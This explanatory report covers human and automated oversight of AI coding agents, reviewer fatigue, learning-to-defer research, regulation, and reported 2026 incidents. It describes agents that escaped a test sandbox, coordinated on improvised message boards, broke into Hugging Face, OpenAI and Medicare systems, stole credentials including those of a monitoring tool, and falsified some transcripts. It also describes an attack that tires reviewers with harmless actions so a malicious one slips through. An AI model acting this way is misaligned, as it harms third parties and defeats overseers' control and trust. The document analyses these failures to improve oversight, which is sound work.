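If an error is 50 times as bad as a handover and the senior is right 90% of the time, the junior should hand over whenever its own chance of success is below 88%. If the senior is right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 58%. The threshold is somewhat higher earlier in the task, because handing over also makes the junior's remaining steps unnecessary.

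These rules work only if the probabilities are roughly right. Turan's monitor gives scores from 0 to 100 that aren't probabilities, so he tried different thresholds and counted the errors at each. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses a second model to estimate the chance that the first model's decision is correct. The study then sets the threshold on a separate set of cases, using the costs of an undetected error and of a human review. It also distinguishes uncertainty due to missing evidence from uncertainty due to a gap in the policy. That distinction is useful for coding agents too, because software can look up who owns a branch, but a person has to decide whether agents may delete former employees' branches if the policy doesn't cover it.

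*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule. An agent escalates to a human if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The rule is crude because a sent email can't be undone, so even a routine one would need approval, however certain the agent was that the user wanted it. But the irreversibility condition doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, so it still works when the monitor is confidently wrong.

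### What happens when the reviewer tires

The rules so far treat the reviewer's miss rate as fixed. In Turan's model, it rises with the number of actions she has already reviewed. Her reliability, the chance that she catches a dangerous action, is

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of reviews so far, *C* is the number she can do before she tires, and *r*min is 0.2, the lowest her reliability can fall. With *C* = 25, she catches everything for the first 25 reviews, and then her reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review. It is 0.6 at the 45th review and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

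Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A language model scored the less clear cases. He then varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through, either because the monitor never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
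|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With *C* = 25, escalating 64% of the actions to the reviewer lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, compared with about 47 when she reviews everything. Asking her less often makes the system safer, but it still misses 42% of the dangerous actions, which is a terrible rate.

This is a simulation on 125 actions with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the shape of its results follows from the fatigue he assumed. If reliability falls with every review after the 25th, extra questions will eventually do more harm than good. Nobody has measured when that happens for people who review agents' actions, or whether their reliability declines in a straight line.

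The model also has only one reviewer, who never rests. If five people with *C* = 25 shared the 125 actions equally, each would review 25 and, by the same formula, nothing would get through. Even at the 64% escalation rate, an average dangerous action would have about a 36% chance of getting through if one reviewer handled all 80 escalated cases, but about 6% if two people split them. So the result reflects how much one person can review in a sitting more than how much human oversight is desirable. Adding a second reviewer or a long break may help far more than improving the threshold.

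A coding agent's ordinary work also differs greatly from Turan's test set, in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. The test cases were deliberately hard, and the monitor could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. When dangerous actions are rare, a monitor can clear most actions with little risk, and the reviewer's workload depends mainly on how many false alarms the monitor raises.

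An attacker could exploit those false alarms by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones that tire the reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, this attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions under a cautious policy that escalates 88% of routine actions. Under a policy that escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeds roughly 80% of the time under either policy. The comparison seems to assume that the looser policy still escalates the malicious action, since otherwise the attack would succeed without tiring the reviewer.

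### Learning to defer

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to give to a person. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trace this work to a 1957 paper by Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues took into account that the person who receives the case has strengths and biases too. The basic rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right about the case. A system may therefore keep a difficult case if the person is even less likely to get it right.

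A human reviewer can handle only a limited number of cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) introduced DeCCaF, which assigns cases to experts with different error rates while respecting each expert's workload limit, and tested it on fraud detection with simulated experts. Assigning the whole batch together matters when capacity is short, because a system that handles cases in order may use up the best expert's capacity before the hardest case arrives.

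DeCCaF assumes that an expert's error rate stays constant. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in FALCON, a method presented in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then tires until accuracy reaches a minimum. Each deferred case adds to the expert's workload, so the system learns to balance the benefit of deferring a case against the attention it will take from later ones. It must also keep the number of deferred cases between a lower and an upper limit. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human involvement.

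The simulation probably overstates the benefit of combining people and AI. The simulated expert's chance of error depends on how tired she is but not on the image, so she is no more likely to err on images that are hard for the AI. Real people and AI systems often struggle with the same cases, as Anthropic's experiment with human testers suggests. FALCON's expert also recovers only between sessions, so the study can't show how useful a break during a session would be.

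Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the form that fatigue takes. Their system adjusts how often it defers to the expert based on whether she has recently been right, so it could capture an afternoon recovery as well as a morning decline. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their false-alarm rate therefore rose from about 17% to 28%. In Turan's model, tired reviewers make the opposite mistake and approve too much. Fatigue can therefore take more than one form, though approving too much is more plausible for permission prompts, where approving is the easy option.

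Mou and colleagues' method requires a record of whether the expert was right, which can exist only for the cases she was given. With permission prompts, even those cases might have no such record. If she approves a deletion and nobody complains, the deletion may have been harmless, or nobody may have noticed the harm yet. Planted commands could supply the missing record. So far, Mou and colleagues have tested their method only with simulated experts, though they took some of the patterns of decline from real people who labelled images.

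### Are people and AI better together?

All of this assumes that a well-designed combination can outperform both the person and the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

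Who was better to begin with made a big difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
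| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI's advice, whereas people who are bad at it overrule correct advice too often. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. An inattentive engineer who could overrule a better monitor would also reject correct warnings too often, which is a reason to let either the engineer or the monitor block an action.

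Later work has complicated this result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same research and found that most studies never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got feedback and with worse results when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, but it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an explanation if they never find out whether it was correct.

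Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the results. Their October analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. People also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

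Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is the finding most relevant to oversight. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the task this way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The larger 2026 analysis found a statistically significant association, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, and the studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways. Few of the experiments resemble a permission prompt, but they are some reason to give the engineer and the monitor separate jobs rather than have both judge every action.

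### Divisions already in use

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox and the reviewing agent left only three questions for the user. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's setup. Few people would tire of answering three questions, but these may not be the ones a person is best placed to answer.

All three concerned actions that the reviewing agent had already refused. A user who looks at them can correct a false alarm, but she can't catch a miss, because any dangerous action among the reviewing agent's 713 approvals has already run. Sending a person only what the monitor has blocked saves her time and makes the agent more useful, but it does little to reduce the monitor's miss rate. To reduce that rate, she has to see some actions that the monitor would have allowed.

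Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and this rule has a similar weakness. Anthropic describes it as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If no user is present, Claude Code ends the process instead.

If the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's March tests, and its errors were independent, three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare. Three in a row therefore usually suggests that the agent is persisting with something or that the request is unclear. Twenty blocks in total is weaker evidence, because a session that sent the classifier 5,000 harmless actions would get about 20 mistaken blocks. The fallback also hands the decision to a person when the session deserves suspicion. That person may read more carefully because prompts have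 become rare, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

Fixed rules should govern some actions, so that nobody has to judge them at the time. Auto mode bans sending secrets outside, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions, which users cannot lift by asking. Claude Code also has "deny" rules, which Anthropic says apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Nor does it automatically approve writes to certain protected locations, except in that mode and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. Such rules need no attention once written, but they suit only actions that are wrong in nearly every case.

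Customers have also added their own ways of dividing the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a tool that let a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, a workplace messaging service. He now uses auto mode for all of his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also forbid commands that delete a folder and everything in it.

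Chad Kunsman at Gusto approves each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. At the healthcare company Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has told auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Both engineers still decide for themselves whether to approve actions that reach other people or are hard to undo. This fits Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are not evidence that the arrangements are safe.

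### One allocation for the coding agent

The threshold rule can turn these habits into a division of work for the engineer who asked her agent to clean up old branches. Reversibility and stakes determine *M*, the harm from a mistake. Ambiguous consent raises *p*, the chance that the action is wrong. The time available affects *c*, the burden of asking. In the table below, one unit is the burden of interrupting her at her desk, and she catches 80% of the dangerous actions she is asked about. The numbers are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own.

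| Proposed action | Cost if wrong | Chance it is wrong | Ask if the chance is above | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local branches that she can restore | 3 | 10% | 42% | Monitor |
| Delete remote branches after "clean up old branches" | 200 | 30% | 0.6% | Engineer |
| Delete a remote branch of her own that she has named | 200 | 0.1% | 0.6% | Monitor |
| Change the structure of the live customer database | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.025% | Person responsible for the database |

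A mistake in either remote deletion would do the same damage, but the engineer has clearly authorised only one of them. The database change is as unlikely to be wrong as the deletion she named, but it needs human review because a mistake would do much more damage. The reviewer should see both the command and a report of what the change did in a trial run.

Most of the agent's work doesn't need a case-by-case decision from a human reviewer or a monitor. The agent can read files and edit the project inside a sandbox without asking, as long as version control keeps earlier versions and someone reviews a sample later. A fixed rule can block it from sending passwords outside the company. If the agent starts killing processes across a cluster, the monitor should pause it immediately and call a person afterwards, because a pause is usually easy to undo and the damage may not be.

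The monitor shouldn't be the only source of the probabilities. If it misreads the engineer's request and puts the chance of a mistake at zero, the question will never reach her under the rule. The team could set a minimum probability for each type of action, based on past incidents and planted tests. With a minimum of 0.1%, any action where a mistake would cause a loss of more than 1,250 units would go to a person, even if the monitor gave a lower probability. This would cover the database change without adding questions about ordinary work.

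The agent doesn't have to stop all work while it waits for an answer. Suppose it reaches the remote branches at midnight and can't get an answer until morning. If it stopped everything, the wait would mean 60 units of lost work. The threshold for asking would rise to 37.5%, so the rule would favour deleting the branches despite a 30% chance that she didn't want that. Instead, the agent can leave the branches alone, work on something else and put the question in her morning list. If nobody answers, the branches should stay.

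The allocation also has to fit within her thirty judgements a day, some of which she should keep for sampled and planted actions. If the agents produce more questions than that, she should start with those where her answer is expected to prevent the most harm, calculated as *p*(1 − *h*)*M*. This is 48 units for the unclear deletion and 4 for the database change. Turan proposes developing this kind of policy, which would weigh the expected benefit of each review against the reviewer's remaining attention, but he hasn't tested one.

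Needing fewer questions is better still. The agent can ask about fourteen branches in one prompt that lists each branch's owner and the date of its last change, and it can send any question about a colleague's branch to that colleague. The company could also set its server to keep deleted branches for thirty days. If restoring one then cost 3 units instead of 200, the agent could delete the old branches without asking, even with a 30% chance that she had meant only the local ones.

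## Who should run the oversight, and who answers for it?

Mistaken deletions are easier to undo if the server keeps deleted branches for thirty days, but that setting has to be made by someone with authority over the server, which neither the engineer nor her monitor has. Before the agent acts, someone also has to decide who will write the monitor's rules, set its thresholds, receive its alerts and have the power to stop the agent. Someone also has to hear complaints and pay for any damage.

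For the coding agent, several parties share these powers. Anthropic writes the core of auto mode's instructions and decides how readily the classifier blocks actions. The engineer's employer can add prohibitions. The engineer can edit some of the rules, see what the classifier has blocked and stop the agent. The colleague whose branch is deleted can only complain afterwards.

Anthropic also sells the working agent, which gives it a stake in where the threshold for blocking actions is set. A mistaken block annoys a paying customer immediately, while a harmful action that gets through may hurt someone who isn't a customer. The engineer has a similar conflict when she reviews her own clean-up, but her employer can give that review to someone else. Anthropic can't do this as easily, because few outsiders have the access they would need. It does have an incentive to be careful, since customers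 would leave if its agent kept destroying their work.

These powers are weaker outside the organisation that holds them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The available controls, and who can use them, differ between settings. The report is about agents that interact with other agents, but the same limit applies when one company's agents reach somebody else's servers, as OpenAI's did twice in the summer of 2026.

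### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act assigns some of these powers for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

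Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. That is a modest demand, and awareness may not help much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate or other figure for how well an overseer has to perform.

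Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second person adds little if both tend to accept the same false matches.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

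A monitoring agent could help a provider comply, but it can't be the overseer, because it isn't a natural person. Suppose an agent screens 5,000 job applications, and a monitor flags 40 whose scores change when the applicant's name changes. A recruiter who examines those 40, and can reverse any decision, is probably better able to do what Article 14 requires than one who skims all 5,000. If the monitor decided every case and no person could see or reverse the result, the system would almost certainly fail to meet that requirement.

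The case in between is harder, because the recruiter can reverse any decision but sees only what the monitor flags. Whether she can oversee the system "effectively" seems to depend on how much the monitor misses and whether she also reads a random sample. The monitor may also count as part of the high-risk system, and she would then have to be able to oversee it and guard against trusting its outputs too readily. This is only a plausible reading of the text until the duties apply and disputes reach the courts.

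Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses, and cleaning up branches isn't one. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Both of OpenAI's 2026 breaches began in internal training or evaluation, so Article 14 would probably not have covered them even if it had been in force.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. The policies depend on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, and Green cites evidence that people can't do this reliably. But an agency can still defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it. This gives the public a false sense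 of security and lets the agency and the algorithm's supplier avoid responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Second, the public reviews that justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval through a democratic process. Before deploying the recruitment agent, an agency would have to test whether recruiters notice bad rejections, since having a recruiter sign off on each rejection would not be enough.

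One reply is that people perform very differently under different conditions. In Yan's study, participants who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is a good reason not to dismiss human reviewers, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because an agency can't know which result to expect without testing.

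Another reply is that catching errors is only one of a person's possible jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility, or treat the people affected with dignity. A rejected applicant may deserve an answer from a human reviewer even if the reviewer rarely changes the outcome. But Green's worry returns if the agency presents the reviewer as a safeguard against error.

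Institutions can also legitimise flawed systems. An audit certificate can give the public false reassurance, just as a recruiter's signature can, and an agency that wants an algorithm will write a favourable justification for it. Green's proposal is harder to apply to private developers, which have no equivalent of a public vote. His case for institutional oversight therefore needs the same kind of evidence that he asks of human reviewers. OpenAI's two breaches provide some of that evidence.

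### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover this kind of research run, but its ordinary cybersecurity tools covered the research environment and raised alerts. OpenAI's technical report describes four times when staff learned that something was wrong.

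| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Evaluations went on in the same environment |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using a software store as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
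| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store | Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the third of these warnings. The monitoring worked at least partly, but the people who received the alerts didn't treat them as a reason to stop. Responders had known about a message board since June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956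 stored secrets. They did so on 19 July, between the alert and the order to stop. The secrets included credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. An evaluation that asks agents to hack will produce activity that looks like hacking, and OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. On-call staff who stopped every suspicious run might have stopped a lot of legitimate research. Even so, unauthorised internet access is a fairly clear breach, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

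Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face knew which of its credentials an intruder had taken, and OpenAI had records of agents collecting credentials. The companies connected this evidence on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

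These evaluations ran without Auto-review. OpenAI says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company later tested. That result is useful, but a flag prevents harm only if it stops the action or leads someone to intervene, and people at OpenAI had already seen several warnings.

### The Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. No one was alerted to the breach while it was happening. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal.

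OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The government was also slow. Its staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

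Kwon said OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. There is some evidence of improvement, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

But voluntary disclosure lets the company with the most to lose choose the timing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a third incident, in which agents took over a wiki, only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That argument is fair, but a company doesn't need a standard to tell victims that it has broken into their systems.

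### Four places to put the institution

Developers and governments have proposed four kinds of institution for this work. They differ in what they can see, whom they depend on, how fast they can act and whether they can stop anything.

| | Access | Independence from the developer | Speed | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Potentially everything | Low | Minutes to hours | Yes, if management grants it |
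| Embedded outside evaluators | Broad, on terms the developer accepts | Moderate | Hours, if they see live alerts | None by default |
| Independent auditors | Records, tests and interviews | Moderate to high, depending on who pays | Weeks to months | Indirect |
| Public regulator | Whatever the law can compel | High | Days to years | Yes, within its jurisdiction |

Of the four, only an internal team could have stopped the agents within hours in July. After the incident, OpenAI gave on-call staff the option to end experiments, and said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if they don't respond. It is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who decides on a pause. This addresses the June failure, because on-call staff would no longer have to judge for themselves how serious a message board was. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research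 model that had driven most of the attack, which shows that the company can act decisively once its leaders are convinced.

An internal team lacks independence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, recommends measures to company leadership but doesn't have the final say. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides higher-level oversight. Neither arrangement prevented the delay over Medicare, and neither gives outsiders a way to learn what the company has found.

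#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already done an early version of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack.

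They had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. From these they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to provide a more complete set of transcripts.

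However, OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the review. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR could state whether it thought anything important was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls. Evaluators who spend months inside a company would probably share this weakness.

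The investigation still gave readers a second account to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Both could be true if the monitors read different records from those METR received, but the published reports don't show whether they did.

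METR's team arrived on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Embedded evaluators could be much faster if they saw alerts as they came in. Someone outside the on-call team's chain of command might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, but could not have reversed it without the right to order a pause, or at least to take the matter to the board.

METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Evaluators would need to see the remediation work that was outside METR's scope.

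Who evaluators report to may matter as much as where they work. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* adds that the experts would have to report to the government. They would need a company's cooperation for their daily work but could disclose their findings without its permission.

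#### Auditors

An auditor arrives too late to stop a particular run but is well placed to find gaps in the oversight. In May 2026, an auditor could have asked which of OpenAI's workloads its chain-of-thought monitors covered, and planted a forbidden action in a research run to see who responded. These checks might have exposed both problems behind the July attack: the missing coverage and the lack of a clear rule about when to stop.

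On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a signatory could end an audit it found too intrusive. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires independent audits by statute.

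California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. Its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach of a statistics portal that hurt nobody might not qualify, even with a delay of 29 days.

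The reliability of an audit also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. A developer that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one can get approval without real scrutiny, so Green's objection applies to audits too. A public body could assign auditors or set the tests they must run, but it would need staff who understand the systems well enough to do so.

The work of overseeing AI is growing faster than the supply of experts who can do it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. In August, METR's researchers had so many long transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

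#### Regulators

Of the four, only a regulator can compel a developer to cooperate. On 10 November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders can't judge how well its own agencies performed.

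The government also plans a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It could apply when a model carries out harmful acts that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a Guardian report. None of this is law yet, and the government had earlier aimed to pass legislation in early 2027.

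Regulators are limited by speed and jurisdiction. A body that takes nine days to pass on an email is too slow to interrupt an intrusion. An Australian regulator can't shut down a training run in an American data centre, though it can impose conditions on companies that want to do business in Australia. The parliamentary committee suggested requiring companies that train advanced models in Australia to give security agencies early access, but this would not have covered a model trained elsewhere.

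A reporting deadline is probably the most useful thing a regulator could add quickly. Enforcing it takes little technical skill, and it removes the developer's discretion at the point where OpenAI used it badly. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support a deadline. The rule would have to name a recipient who reads the reports at once. The deadline should run from the first credible evidence of a breach, because a developer could always put off a deadline that started only once it understood the facts.

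### Appeals

If the classifier mistakenly blocks the engineer's deletion, she can usually lift the block by naming the branch. Codex sends a user's objection back to the same reviewing agent that refused the action, which is fine for a misunderstanding. For blocks that users can't lift, an employer could let its security team decide, and each successful appeal would be evidence of a false alarm.

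Appeals reveal much less about harmful actions that the monitor allowed, because people appeal only if they know they were harmed. Services Australia knew nothing until OpenAI's email. People outside the company therefore have to be told what happened before they can use any right to complain. The EU's AI Act partly meets this need for high-risk systems. Someone adversely affected by a significant decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role. The explanation makes the decision easier to challenge but doesn't reverse it.

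### Liability

Courts have been reluctant to accept the argument that an AI system, rather than the company using it, is responsible for what it does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The same year, an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. A supplier may therefore be liable along with its customer.

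Tracing the harm to a company in the first place is harder. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap and propose a registry that would link every agent to a responsible person or company. They are promoting their own system, but the gap is real. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack for days before anyone could say whose agents were behind it.

Once the company is known, the usual question is whether it took reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues argue that a developer can't avoid liability by saying that nobody could have predicted an agent's exact behaviour. Generally, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make it so. After July 2026, any large developer would find it difficult to claim that it could not foresee an agent escaping a test.

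Some would go further and impose strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. Suppose that monitoring every research run would cost $10 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 million loss to others from 5% to 1%. The monitoring would prevent an expected $20 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a developer might still skip it, hoping no court would find out. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for any harm whether or not it had been careful, so it would have reason to buy the monitoring even if no outsider could inspect it. Blycha and colleagues object that companies may be unable to manage or insure such a large risk, which could discourage the use of agents altogether.

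California is now testing the existing law. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for failing to secure and monitor its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, and counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The court has yet to rule on the allegations.

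The state wants better monitoring, secure test environments and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. Information Age reported that by early October OpenAI was spending more than twice that every day on its review of past incidents. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. Still, an order to change how OpenAI monitors its tests would probably matter more than the fines.

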